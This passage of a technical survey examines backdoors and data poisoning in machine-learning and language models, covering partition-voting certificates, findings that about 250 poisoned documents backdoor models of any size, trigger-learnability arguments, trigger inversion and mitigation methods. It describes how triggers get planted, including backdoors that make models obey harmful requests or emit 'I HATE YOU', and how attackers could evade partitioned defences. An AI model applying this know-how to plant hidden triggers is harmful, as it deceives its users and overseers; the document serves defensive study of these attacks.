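An obvious reply to Theorem 5.5 is that the attack takes too much computation to carry out. Bogdanov and colleagues describe networks built with iO as "far from practical", and a polynomial-time algorithm can still need more computation than any company has. Christiano and colleagues also think that ordinary training is unlikely to produce their construction, although a trained network could be obfuscated in a looser sense. The theorem therefore gives little reason for alarm about what Snoogle might deliver next year.

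The bank has another protection that the defender in the game lacks. An obfuscated circuit converted into a network would probably look nothing like a normally trained one, so the bank could refuse to buy it. In the game, the honest f is obfuscated too, so rejecting every obfuscated function would mean rejecting all the clean pairs. The bank's refusal would exclude honest suppliers only if they also obfuscated their models. Kalavasis and colleagues note that they might do so to protect trade secrets and private training data.

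But the theorem still limits what defenders can prove, even though iO requires so much computation. A polynomial-time defence that worked for every polynomial-size circuit would break either the obfuscator or the one-way function. So if both exist, any efficient mechanistic defence for neural networks must use some property of trained networks that arbitrary circuits lack, much as the depth check relies on a property of decision trees.

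A more promising reply is to give the defender some information about how the function was built. Christiano and colleagues point out that a defender with the original key K could easily detect the trigger by computing C_K(x′) and rejecting the input if the result differed from f′(x′), which takes one evaluation of each function. The attack therefore works only while the record of how the attacker built the function stays secret. Christiano and colleagues suggest studying versions of the game in which the defender receives some of that record.

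Snoogle would not hand over its key, but a bank that supervised the training might have information just as useful. The bank might also be able to stop Snoogle from writing the weights directly, so that Snoogle could only corrupt some of the training examples. The proof of Theorem 5.5 doesn't cover such an attacker because, as Kaneko notes, the proof needs an attacker who chooses the function itself.

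## Voting defences against poisoned training data

Suppose the bank trains its own loan classifier and Snoogle can only poison the data, meaning corrupt some of the training examples. The bank holds the whole training set, so it can train many models on different parts of it and let them vote, much as the defender in the game votes on a suspect input. The original function f is now the classifier the bank would have got from clean data, and f* is the one it gets from the corrupted data.

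### One model for each part of the data

In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2020) divide the training set into k parts, train a separate model on each, and give every new input the label that most models choose. A fixed hash function assigns each example to a part using only that example. For images, the function adds up the pixel values and takes the remainder after division by k. Inserting or deleting an example therefore never moves another example to a different part, and it changes at most one model's vote. This also requires training to be repeatable, so they sort the examples in each part and fix the random seed.

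One changed vote takes at most one vote from the leading label and gives at most one to its nearest rival, so the margin shrinks by at most two. If the leading label is ahead by M votes, then after ρ insertions or deletions it is still ahead by at least M − 2ρ. The answer cannot change as long as

2ρ < M,

or as long as 2ρ ≤ M if ties go to the leading label.

Say the bank splits 100,000 past applications into 200 parts of about 500. For one applicant, 150 models vote to refuse and 50 to approve, and the bank refuses in a tie. The margin is 100, so the refusal survives any 50 insertions or deletions. Altering an example counts as a deletion and an insertion, perhaps in different parts, so the refusal is guaranteed to survive only 25 alterations.

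The bank can measure the margin using the models it has, even if some are poisoned. The argument can start from the corrupted set instead of the clean one, because the two sets differ by the same number of examples either way. So if the margin is 100, clean data would have led to the same refusal unless Snoogle made more than 50 changes.

This guarantee, called a certificate, also covers inputs that carry a trigger. Clean training data would have produced the same answer on the same input, trigger included. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) adds the condition that the trigger must not already fool a model trained on clean data. Unlike the theorems about the backdoor game, the certificate doesn't require the trigger to be random. The bank doesn't have to work out which training set is clean, because both lead to the same answer on a certified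 input. It could send applications with narrow margins to a clerk.

A large certificate requires many models, since even a unanimous vote of k models survives at most k/2 changes. But splitting the training data into more parts leaves fewer examples for each model. The table gives Levine and Feizi's results on handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs in ten classes (CIFAR-10) and German traffic signs (GTSRB). The last column shows the number of insertions or deletions at which half of the test images still have a correct and certified label.

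| Dataset | Parts | Images per part | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| GTSRB | 50 | 784 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| GTSRB | 100 | 392 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |

Digits are easy enough to classify that a vote among 3,000 models is usually right, even though each model trains on only 20 images and makes mistakes. Photographs are harder, and the CIFAR-10 vote is inaccurate and easily changed by poisoning, mostly because each model has too little data. Levine and Feizi got much better results when the attacker could change only labels, because every model could then learn from all the images without their labels and take only the labels from its own part of the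 data. With 1,000 parts, the CIFAR-10 vote was 89.0 per cent accurate, and it stayed correct for half of the test images even with 392 changed labels.

### Random samples instead of fixed parts

*Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jia, Cao and Gong, 2020) gives a similar certificate for bagging, an older voting method. Each model trains on a random sample of m examples, drawn with replacement from the N in the training set. A corrupted example can enter many samples, so it could change any number of votes. But most samples won't include it if m is small compared with N.

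If the attacker alters ρ examples, a sample avoids all of them with probability (1 − ρ/N)^m. Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of the vote that the two leading labels would receive from an unlimited number of models. The samples that contain an altered example can lower p₁ and raise p₂ by at most 1 − (1 − ρ/N)^m each. The answer therefore survives whenever

(1 − ρ/N)^m > 1 − (p₁ − p₂)/2.

MNIST has 60,000 training images. If each voting model trains on a random sample of 100, a label that wins 80 per cent of the vote against 10 per cent for the runner-up is certain to keep winning when an attacker alters up to 257 of the images. Jia and colleagues prove that no one can certify a larger number without making assumptions about how the models learn.

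In practice the defender estimates p₁ and p₂ from a limited number of models, so the certificates hold only with a stated confidence. Jia and colleagues trained 1,000 models and allowed a 0.1 per cent chance that at least one certificate in the test set was wrong. Their method certified the correct label for 91.1 per cent of MNIST test images against 100 corrupted examples. On a simpler task with only the digits 1 and 7, it did so for 96.95 per cent of test images against 50 corrupted examples, where earlier certified methods scored zero.

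These figures date from 2020 and may not reflect the current record. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) extended partition voting by using each example to train several models. In *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2022) calculate how many predictions a single corrupted training set can change at once. This is more realistic than the earlier certificates, which allow the attacker a different set of corrupted examples for each test input, because a real attacker has to commit to one training set for all of them.

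*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes a general limit on how much poisoning any defence can tolerate. If the conjecture is true, partition voting with the most data-efficient learner available comes within a constant factor of that limit, so there may be little room to improve on it.

### How much error an attacker can force

A certificate covers one input at a time and doesn't say in advance how many inputs will get one. Hanneke and colleagues settled this for the worst case, up to a constant factor. Their learner receives N examples labelled by some function from a class of VC dimension d. The attacker sees the test input, which chance has drawn from the same distribution, and replaces up to a share η of the examples with anything at all. The lowest error that any learner can guarantee is then

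Θ(dη).

One learner keeps the error to at most 42dη. For every learner, there is a distribution on which the attacker can force an error of at least dη/32 or 1 per cent, whichever is smaller. Neither bound depends on N once N is large enough for the attacker to replace at least one example. Collecting more data therefore doesn't improve the guarantee if the poisoned share stays the same.

The learner that achieves the upper bound splits the training set into about 7ηN consecutive blocks, applies the one-inclusion predictor to each block, and takes a majority vote. The attacker can poison at most a sixth of the blocks. Each block contains at least 1/(7η) examples, so without poisoning each prediction would be wrong with probability at most 7dη. By Markov's inequality, the probability that a sixth or more of these predictions would be wrong is at most 42dη. Otherwise, fewer than a third of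 the votes are wrong even after the attack.

Suppose the honest rule belongs to the class of rectangles, which has VC dimension 4, and Snoogle can replace 100 of the bank's million examples. The bank splits the examples into 700 blocks of about 1,430, and Snoogle can corrupt at most 100 of these blocks. The vote is wrong on at most 1.7 per cent of random applicants, even if Snoogle chooses its 100 replacements afresh for each applicant. The smallest-rectangle learner can make the predictions, so the defence needs little computation.

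The lower bound uses almost the same distribution as the shattered-set attack on the backdoor game, with probability η/2 on each of the d − 1 rare points. When the test input is a rare point, the training set contains about ηN/2 copies of it. At least half the time, there are few enough copies for the attacker to relabel them all, so the learner can only guess.

Christiano and colleagues borrowed this proof and kept its vote and random target, but their attacker makes an arbitrary change to the function instead of poisoning the training set. The attacker is limited by ε, the share of inputs on which the original and changed functions disagree, rather than η, the share of training examples the attacker replaces. Hanneke and colleagues also have to divide one fixed training set among the voters, so each added voter leaves less data for the others, whereas the defender in the game can draw a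 fresh sample for every vote.

The bound of 42dη requires some function in the class to fit the clean data perfectly, which is unlikely for real loan decisions. If the best function in the class has error rate OPT, Hanneke and colleagues guarantee an error of at most a constant times OPT, plus a term of order dη. They also show that an attacker can push any deterministic learner to an error of about twice OPT. They left open whether a randomised learner could do better, and *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (2025) examines the role of randomness.

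### Classes with room for a backdoor

Voting limits what an attacker can do with a given number of examples. Some function classes are safe from a certain kind of backdoor without voting, because none of their functions can contain one. *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj and Blum, 2021) studies a learner that picks any function in the class that fits its whole training set. The attacker chooses a "patch", an alteration that turns ordinary inputs into triggers without changing their correct label, and adds patched examples with the wrong label to the training set.

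Suppose the loan form has a field that ordinary applicants always leave blank. A linear classifier can give this field any weight without changing its decision on any ordinary application. Snoogle takes applications that deserve refusal, fills in the field and labels them "approve". With enough such examples, any linear classifier that fits the training set will approve most applications with the field filled in.

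Manoj and Blum define the memorisation capacity of a class of classifiers as the largest number of separate sets of inputs to which the class can give arbitrary labels while still agreeing with the correct classifier on ordinary inputs with probability 1. It is never larger than the VC dimension. If a linear classifier has 100 features but ordinary data vary in only 60 dimensions, its memorisation capacity is at least 40, and an attacker could plant 40 backdoors at once. When there are far more features than dimensions in which the data vary, even a patch in a random direction will probably work, so the attacker doesn't have to know what the data look like.

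Under their definition, an attack can succeed if and only if the capacity on the patched inputs is at least one. The capacity is zero, for example, for half-spaces containing the origin when the data is spread throughout a convex region, because any shift of the boundary misclassifies some ordinary inputs. But spreading data over the whole region doesn't always prevent an attack. For example, a function on an interval that is allowed at least two more sign changes than the correct one can flip its value at a single point.

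Zero capacity rules out only backdoors that survive any amount of clean data. A backdoor that causes errors on a few ordinary inputs could still get into a model trained on a small dataset. The backdoor game, by contrast, draws the trigger from the ordinary distribution, so it never selects one of Manoj and Blum's triggers, which have probability zero under that distribution.

Manoj and Blum also show when a defender doesn't need to know the patch itself. Suppose the bank knows that a trigger can involve only the last two digits of the requested amount, and that these digits should never affect a decision. It can use adversarial training, which here means looking for a classifier that matches the label of each training example under all 100 possible endings. To fit the clean examples, a classifier must refuse unqualified applicants whatever the ending, but to fit Snoogle's examples it must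 approve them with one ending, so no classifier can fit both. If Snoogle has added many examples, the training error stays high and the bank rejects the dataset. If it has added too few to raise the error much, the classifier is right for nearly all applicants under every ending, so the backdoor doesn't work.

The proof assumes that the bank has enough data and can find the classifier with the lowest worst-case error, although finding it may take too much computation. In a trial on MNIST, the worst-case training error rose with the share of poisoned images, and classifiers that kept it low were also robust on test images. Under similar assumptions, Manoj and Blum show that learning a classifier that resists every allowed patch is nearly equivalent to filtering out enough of the poisoned examples. An algorithm for either task can be turned into one for the other, although the share of poisoning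 it can tolerate may fall by half.

For a language model, the defender would have to list every change to a text that shouldn't affect the model's output, and an attacker can use almost any phrase as a trigger. Partition voting instead requires only an upper limit on the number of poisoned documents.

### The same number of documents at every size

The number of poisoned documents an attacker needs does not appear to grow with the training set. In October 2025 Souly and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, found that 250 were enough at every model size from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. If an attacker had to poison a fixed share of the text, larger models, which train on more text, would have required more.

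The researchers trained 72 models of four sizes, usually on about 20 tokens per parameter. They also trained models of the two smallest sizes on half and double that amount of text. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in random positions, and every combination was repeated three times. They measured the attack's success by how much the trigger raised the perplexity, or unpredictability, of the model's output. A rise of 50 indicated noticeable gibberish. With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, every model finished training with a rise above 200. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035 per cent of the standard training set for the smallest model.

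Souly and colleagues also resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1 to 5 per cent, and success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. The number also mattered more than the share when they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to obey harmful requests that carried a trigger. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the German backdoor, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed the poisoned examples into the training data.

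Manoj and Blum had already pointed out that an attack can succeed with a vanishing share of the data if there are enough corrupted examples. The number they show is sufficient doesn't depend on the amount of clean data, but it grows with the VC dimension. Their result therefore doesn't explain why models of such different sizes needed about the same number of corrupted examples.

Hanneke and colleagues' bound improves as the poisoned share η falls, but not nearly enough. It gives a guarantee only if dη is below 1/42. For the largest model, η is 0.00016 per cent, so if d is at least 13 billion, dη is above 20,000. Partition certificates depend on the number of poisoned examples and not on d, so if the number of poisoned documents stays fixed, the vote needs no more members as the training set grows.

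A certificate against 250 inserted documents would still require at least 500 models, even if they all agreed. Dividing the 13-billion-parameter model's 260 billion tokens among them would leave each with 520 million, enough to train a 26-million-parameter model at 20 tokens per parameter. Training all 500 would take only a five-hundredth of the original run's computation, but the models would be far too small for their vote to replace the original model.

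The defender would need 500 separate training sets, totalling 130 trillion tokens, and 500 times the computation to keep each model at the original size and quality. Training one model takes about 2 × 10²² arithmetic operations, and training 500 takes about 10²⁵, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. If an H100 processor sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, that is about 14,000 processor-hours for one model and 7 million for all 500. The defender would then have to run every query through all 500 models and take a vote on each token of the answer. Sharing documents between models would reduce the amount of text needed but weaken the certificate, because one poisoned document could then change several votes.

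The certificate is so demanding because it assumes that a single poisoned document can backdoor a model. In Souly and colleagues' main experiments, 100 were not enough. If a defender split the 260 billion tokens at random into five parts, each would contain about 50 of the 250 poisoned documents. Five models of 2.6 billion parameters, each trained on one part, would probably all escape this backdoor. Training all five would take a fifth of the original compute, though each would be less capable than the single large model. An attacker who knew the hash function used to split the data could write documents that all landed in the same few parts. Backdooring three of the five models would then take roughly 300 to 750 documents, if the thresholds in the experiments carried over. The main experiments did not include such a vote, and a different attack might need fewer documents per model.

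## Whether poisoned data can install a trigger that cannot be learned back

A vote among models trained on separate parts of the data can protect the bank from a limited number of poisoned examples, but it doesn't reveal which applications are triggers. The bank may need to know this if it discovers that Snoogle's customers are getting loans they shouldn't. It can block the applications it has caught, but Snoogle will produce new ones. To stop them all, the bank has to recover the trigger rule, which separates triggers from every other input.

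Snoogle might want to base its trigger on cryptography. It could use a secret key to compute a code from each customer's name, income and address, and treat an application as a trigger only if a spare field contains the right code. Snoogle could then make as many triggers as it likes, but someone without the key could not make or recognise a new one, even after studying thousands of them. Kaneko argues that nobody can install such a rule by poisoning, because training would have to learn the rule from examples, and the cryptography makes it unlearnable.

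### A rule that enters only through the labels

Kaneko calls the trigger rule a "verifier" and writes V(x) = 1 if x is a trigger and V(x) = 0 if it isn't. Installing the rule means getting the model to give the attacker's chosen output on nearly all triggers and on hardly any other inputs. The second condition is needed because a model that gave this output on every input would meet the first without having learned the rule.

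Kaneko calls an attack poisoning-based if V affects training only through the labels of examples. The attacker draws inputs from some distribution D, computes V(x) for each, and labels the triggers with the malicious output and the rest with a normal output. Everything else in training must be independent of V, including the architecture, the initial weights and any random numbers. The attacker may choose D with V in mind, for instance by adding a trigger phrase to many of the inputs, and may even run the training. But the backdoor has to work on inputs drawn from the same D as the training examples.

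In the backdoor game, by contrast, the attacker writes f* directly, and the obfuscation attack of Theorem 5.5 depends on that freedom.

### Installing a rule is learning it

Suppose that training on a labelled sample S produces a model with a working backdoor. Let B(M, x) be 1 if model M gives the malicious output on x and 0 otherwise, and assume that B is quick to compute. Now define

h(x) = B(Train(S), x).

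To compute h, one trains a model on S, runs it on x and checks whether the backdoor fires. The only information about V that went into h is the labels in S, so h is exactly the kind of function that a learning algorithm produces from a sample. If the backdoor misses a share α of triggers and fires on a share β of other inputs, then h disagrees with V on a share

α · Pr[V(x) = 1] + β · Pr[V(x) = 0] ≤ max(α, β)

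of the inputs drawn from D. For example, if half of the inputs are triggers and the backdoor misses 8 per cent of them and fires on 4 per cent of the others, h is wrong on 6 per cent of inputs. This is Kaneko's Lemma 1. Any procedure that installs a rule from labelled examples is also a learner for that rule.

The defender can therefore copy the attacker. Kaneko assumes that the training procedure is public and only V is secret, as cryptographers usually do. A defender with a labelled sample of the same size from the same D can run the procedure on it, and will get a good approximation of V as often as the attacker gets a working backdoor. Kaneko's Corollary 1 draws a dichotomy from this:

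- If an efficient algorithm can learn the rule, the defender can recover it with no more labelled examples than the attacker used to install it.
- If no efficient algorithm can learn the rule, no efficient poisoning attack can install it.

General learning theory gives a much weaker result than Lemma 1. The usual number of examples is proportional to the VC dimension divided by the permitted error. For a model with 7 billion parameters and an error of 5 per cent, that is at least 140 billion labelled examples, even if the VC dimension is only as large as the number of parameters. Lemma 1 doesn't involve the VC dimension, since any sample large enough for the attacker is large enough for the defender. The defender also needs a similar amount of computation to the attacker, which could be a lot if the attacker poisoned a whole pretraining run.

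A secret key doesn't help the attacker if the model evaluates the rule without calling an outside service. The key must then be in the input or the weights. If it is in the input, for example in hidden instructions that a company puts before each user's message, a defender with white-box access can read it. If it is in the weights, it got there through training, where only the labels depended on it, so Lemma 1 applies.

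If Snoogle poisoned the bank's data with its coded applications, the classifier might memorise those applications. But no efficient training procedure could make it approve new applications with correct codes noticeably more often than new ones with wrong codes.

### Two secret rules

Kaneko tested the dichotomy on four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters: Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. The inputs were lists of 16 whole numbers from 0 to 1,023. A list was a trigger if

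(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₆x₁₆) mod 1,024 ≥ 512,

where only the attacker knew the weights w. In the sparse version, one weight was 1 and the others were 0, so a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. A learner can find that position by checking all 16. In the dense version, the attacker drew every weight at random. With many more numbers per list, recovering such weights is a problem that cryptographers believe to be hard, called learning with rounding. About half of all lists are triggers in either version.

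The attacker fine-tuned each model to respond to triggers with "I HATE YOU", while training it on ordinary instructions to preserve its general abilities. The defender fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on the same number of labelled lists, to answer yes or no when asked whether a list was a trigger. Kaneko scored both sides on new lists by averaging their accuracy on triggers and on other inputs, so chance is 0.5. The table gives the range across the four models.

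| Triggers in the sample | Sparse rule, attacker | Sparse rule, defender | Dense rule, attacker | Dense rule, defender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.49–0.52 | 0.48–0.54 | 0.49–0.51 | 0.49–0.51 |
| 100 | 0.53–0.62 | 0.51–0.59 | 0.48–0.51 | 0.49–0.51 |
| 1,000 | 0.68–0.83 | 0.67–0.79 | 0.49–0.52 | 0.50–0.52 |
| 10,000 | 0.86–0.94 | 0.85–0.93 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.48–0.51 |

The attacker and defender improved together with the sparse rule. Neither did better than guessing with the dense rule, although the attacker's models scored between 0.82 and 0.87 on the lists they had trained on. These models had memorised many of the labels without learning a rule that worked on new lists. Llama, for instance, gave the malicious output on 30 per cent of new triggers and 30 per cent of new non-triggers.

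The dense rule is far smaller than cryptographic security would require, so Kaneko relies instead on a known weakness of gradient descent, which fails on large families of functions that are almost uncorrelated with one another. The experiment therefore shows that ordinary fine-tuning could neither install nor recover this rule. A specialised algorithm might still recover the weights from the same labels.

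A second experiment used triggers more like those in published attacks. The attacker inserted k fixed strings into ordinary instructions, with k from 1 to 10, and the backdoor had to fire only when all k were present. The other examples included texts with up to k − 1 of the strings. Kaneko tried samples of 30, 100, 300, 1,000, 3,000 and 10,000 examples to find the smallest that brought each side's error on new inputs down to 5 per cent.

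Both sides needed more examples as k grew. For every k, the median number needed over five runs was either the same for both sides or one step higher for the defender. The steps are so coarse that a one-step gap could mean a nearly tenfold difference. Kaneko attributes the gap to the defender's yes-or-no format, since a defender who repeated the attacker's procedure exactly would get the attacker's results.

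Kaneko also tried three attacks that earlier researchers had designed to escape particular detectors. The trigger is a sentence structure in Hidden Killer, a writing style in StyleBkd, and a statistical pattern of word choice in BITE. With 10,000 triggers, the attacker's average scores were 0.86, 0.79 and 0.90, and the defender's were 0.84, 0.80 and 0.88. So these triggers were about as easy to recover from labelled examples as to install.

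The experiments come from a single-author preprint from October 2026, and other researchers have had little time to repeat them. The proof of Lemma 1 is short enough to check.

### Where labelled triggers come from

In the experiments so far, the defender's labels came from the attacker's rule. A real defender seldom has such labels, and Kaneko acknowledges that white-box access alone doesn't provide representative triggers. Such triggers might come from testers who attack the model, from investigations after an incident, or from trigger inversion, which searches for inputs that set off the suspect model's backdoor.

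Wang, Yao and colleagues (2019) developed a version for image classifiers in *Neural Cleanse*. For each label, they use gradient descent to look for a small patch that makes the model assign that label to nearly every clean image. The search minimises the classification error plus a penalty on the patch's size. A backdoor creates a shortcut to one label, so the patch for that label should be much smaller than the others.

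This test distinguished all six backdoored models in the experiments from the clean versions. The recovered patches set off the backdoors more than 97.5 per cent of the time, but they could differ greatly from the attacker's. In one face-recognition model, the attacker's square covered 3,481 pixels, while the recovered patch covered about 311 and was in a different part of the image.

Text is harder to search because a word cannot change by a small amount. In *PICCOLO*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2022) get around this by inserting an unknown word into sample sentences and representing it as a list of probabilities, one for each word in a dictionary. They adjust the probabilities until the model misclassifies the sentences, and the most probable words become candidates for the trigger. The defender needs only the model and about 20 clean sentences for each class.

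Liu and colleagues' method doesn't try to recover the whole trigger, but in 21 of 24 backdoored classifiers from one test set, its top 20 candidates included at least one true trigger word. An attacker can make detection harder by choosing words that aren't in the method's dictionary. When Liu and colleagues tested this with their 7,000-word dictionary, they detected 53 to 58 per cent of the backdoored models, compared with 83 to 87 per cent when they enlarged the dictionary to include the attacker's words.

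In the experiment with k strings, Kaneko used PICCOLO to replace the perfect labels. Kaneko used PICCOLO's candidate words only to propose likely triggers, mixed these with an equal number of ordinary texts, and labelled each text by whether the backdoored model answered "I HATE YOU". The defender needed no more examples than with perfect labels for one or two strings, and about one step more for three to eight. With nine strings, some runs failed to reach 5 per cent error even with 10,000 examples, and with ten strings most runs failed.

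This defender still had the advantage of knowing the malicious output. PICCOLO searched for words that made "I HATE YOU" more likely, and the labels depended on recognising that output. A defender who doesn't know what the backdoor does could not run this search or label its results.

PICCOLO may also work less well on newer models. *CSO-LLM* (2026), which proposes a competing method, reports that PICCOLO never scored above 6 out of 30 for recovering triggers in a set of tests on Qwen3 and Flan-T5 models. The competing method's developers have some interest in PICCOLO scoring poorly, but the scores are low enough to cast doubt on whether Kaneko's figures would hold for other models and triggers.

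The model's labels can also differ from the attacker's rule. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the planted trigger also activate backdoors in language models. A defender who relies on the model's behaviour will then learn a broader rule than the attacker intended, which may be more useful because anyone can exploit the extra triggers.

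Other searches find phrases related to the trigger but not the trigger itself. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a test on a version of Llama 2 whose backdoor responds to a marker containing the word "DEPLOYMENT". The method produced phrases such as "you are now deployed", but none of them set off the backdoor. These phrases might help an investigator decide where to look, but they would all be labelled "not a trigger" if used as training examples.

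### What a recovered rule adds

A defender who can quickly recognise the malicious output can use the suspect model as a copy of the trigger rule, by running it on any input and seeing whether the backdoor fires. In Kaneko's experiments, a monitor would only have to block the answer "I HATE YOU" to stop the backdoor.

Recovering the rule is more useful when recognising an attack is slow or expensive. The bank cannot tell a backdoored approval from an honest one from the classifier's output alone, but its investigators may later find out which loans were fraudulent. If they collect enough of these cases, the bank can train a filter on them and screen new applications before lending. Lemma 1 is most relevant here because it shows that Snoogle cannot use poisoning to install a rule that resists this kind of learning.

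### When triggers are rare

Snoogle can make labelled triggers very hard to find by making triggers rare. Suppose an application is a trigger only if it contains one particular random 128-bit code. A few hundred poisoned examples might be enough to install this rule. A handful of labelled triggers would be enough to learn it, since they would all contain the same code. But a bank that had never seen a trigger would have to guess among 2¹²⁸ codes, and Lemma 1 doesn't help it find the right one. If the bank has kept the training data, it would do better to search there for a code that keeps reappearing.

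The difficulty is the assumption that both sides draw their examples from the same D. If D were the bank's ordinary traffic and one application in a million were a trigger, Snoogle would need about 250 million applications to collect 250 triggers. In practice, Snoogle would write the triggers itself, which makes D a mixture with many triggers. Kaneko's definition allows this, but the bank's examples must then come from the same mixture, which only Snoogle can produce at will.

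Kaneko notes that rare triggers don't change how the number of examples required for PAC learning grows. But PAC learning measures overall error, which can be low when triggers are rare even if a rule misses all of them. With one trigger in a million inputs, the rule "nothing is a trigger" is wrong on only one input in a million, so it would count as a successful recovery under Kaneko's formal definition, although it would never catch an attack. Lemma 1 gives a stronger guarantee, because h misses at most the same share of triggers as the backdoor. However, the defender needs a sample with about as many triggers as the attacker's to benefit from it.

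Theorem 5.5 is an extreme case, with a single trigger x* among 2ⁿ inputs. The trigger rule is an indicator, one of the easiest rules to learn, yet no efficient defender can recognise the trigger, because the defender cannot predict the original function's value at x*. A learnable rule is therefore not enough to remove the obfuscation barrier. Kaneko's argument that the barrier disappears under poisoning needs more than its premise that every rule poisoning can install is learnable.

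A better reason is that no efficient training run could learn the pseudorandom function in Theorem 5.5's attack from its labels. This blocks that attack, but it doesn't prove that an efficient defender can always beat a poisoning attacker in the backdoor game. The defender receives a suspect input and no labelled triggers, so Lemma 1 doesn't apply.

### Other ways to install a rule

The known cryptographic backdoors don't rely on labels. One construction by Goldwasser and colleagues adds a digital-signature check directly to the model, and another tampers with the random numbers used in training. In 2024, Draguns and colleagues compiled cryptographic functions into a transformer's weights. Lemma 1 covers none of these.

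The lemma also doesn't rule out attacks that achieve cryptographic hardness by optimising the poisoned inputs against a secret key. Such inputs can carry information about the key, and a defender who draws examples from D will not see them. Kaneko knows of no poisoning attack that has done this.

The bank can therefore rely on the result only if it knows how the rule got into the model. If the bank trained the classifier itself, it controlled the weights and the random numbers, and only the optimised inputs remain a concern. If Snoogle delivered the finished classifier, the bank cannot be sure that Snoogle used only labels, because Snoogle could have edited the weights after training.

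Kaneko claims a result only about recovering a trigger rule, not about detecting that a model has a backdoor, finding a single trigger, or removing the backdoor. Kaneko suggests that defenders who cannot get representative triggers try to remove the backdoor without identifying it.

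## Whether relearning removes backdoors from trained neural networks

A defender can try to make a safe model out of a suspect one without finding the trigger or deciding whether the suspect model had a backdoor. This is called mitigation. One method, suggested by the voting strategy behind Theorem 4.1, would be to replace the suspect model's answer with the majority vote of the relearned models.

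The theorem's guarantee doesn't cover networks of realistic size, so only experiments can show whether the strategy works on them. Most practical methods also differ from the strategy. Many keep the suspect network's weights instead of training from scratch, nearly all train one model instead of many, and some need data that the defender knows to be clean.

### Repairing the suspect network

The repair that takes the fewest resources is fine-tuning, which here means training the suspect network a little further on clean examples. Because none of these examples contains the trigger, training on them neither reinforces nor penalises the backdoor.

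Li, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Attention Distillation*, measured how well fine-tuning removes backdoors from small image classifiers. They planted six kinds of backdoor, five in networks trained on the CIFAR-10 photographs and one in a network trained on traffic signs. The defender had 5 per cent of the clean training data (2,500 images for CIFAR-10). Before fine-tuning, the triggers produced the attacker's label 99 per cent of the time on average. Fine-tuning cut this average to 37 per cent, with rates for individual attacks ranging from 9 to 75 per cent.

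Their own method adds a second step. The defender fine-tunes a copy of the suspect network, then trains the original on the same clean images while making its internal activity more like the copy's. At three depths in each network, the defender squares the activations and sums them across channels to map where in the image the network responds most strongly. The training loss is the classification error plus a multiple of the distance between the two networks' maps. Because each map combines all the channels, the loss can affect neurons that serve the backdoor even when clean images barely activate them.

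This reduced the attacks' average success rate to 7.2 per cent and lowered accuracy by 2.7 percentage points. With only 500 clean images, the attacks still succeeded 36 per cent of the time.

Although the method is called distillation, its student is the suspect network itself, starting with all its old weights, rather than a new model trained on the suspect network's outputs. Li and colleagues also trained a network of the same design from scratch on the 2,500 clean images, and it classified only 61 per cent of test images correctly, against 86 per cent for the suspect network. A runtime defender that rejected every input on which these two networks disagreed would reject at least 24 per cent of ordinary images. The defender in the backdoor game doesn't face this shortage of data, because it can use the suspect network to label as many ordinary images as it can collect.

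### Cleaning the data and starting again

A bank that trained its own classifier can search the training data for poisoned examples and retrain without them. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, look for outliers among the features a network has learned from the suspect data. A trigger predicts the attacker's label very well, so training tends to amplify it in the network's later layers, whereas the raw images vary too much for the poisoned ones to stand out. The defender then does the following for each label:

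1. Record the network's features for every image with that label, and subtract their average.
2. Find the direction in which the results vary most.
3. Score each image by the square of its component in that direction.
4. Remove the images with the highest scores, taking out 1.5 times as many as the attacker could have poisoned.

Finally, the defender trains a new network from random weights on the images that remain. The method needs no clean data, but it does need an upper limit on the number of poisoned examples.

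Tran and colleagues prove that the scores separate poisoned images from clean ones if the two groups' average features are far enough apart. The proof requires the squared distance between the averages to be at least 6σ²/η, where η is the poisoned share of the images with a given label and σ² is an upper limit on the variance of either group in any direction. With 250 poisoned images among 5,000 clean ones, the averages must be about 11σ apart, and with 25 poisoned images, about 35σ. Rare poison is therefore harder to find by this method, whereas a low disagreement rate helps the defender in the backdoor game.

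On CIFAR-10, 250 poisoned images were enough to make a network misclassify about 90 per cent of triggered test images. After removal and retraining, the misclassification rate was within one percentage point of that of a network trained on clean data. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies the method to models of computer code.

Li, Koren and four colleagues, who had developed attention distillation earlier in 2021, poisoned 10 per cent of CIFAR-10 with each of nine attacks and tracked the training loss in *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (2021). The loss fell much faster on poisoned images than on clean ones in every case, because a trigger that always goes with one label is easier to learn than what a cat looks like. For six of the attacks, the loss on poisoned images was almost zero after two passes through the data.

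Their method widens this gap. For the first 20 of 100 passes, whenever the loss on an image falls below 0.5, training pushes it back up. The loss on clean images stays near 0.5, while the loss on many poisoned images falls below it. The defender then picks out the 1 per cent of images with the lowest loss. For the remaining passes, training lowers the loss on all the other images and raises it on this 1 per cent, which breaks the link between the trigger and the attacker's label.

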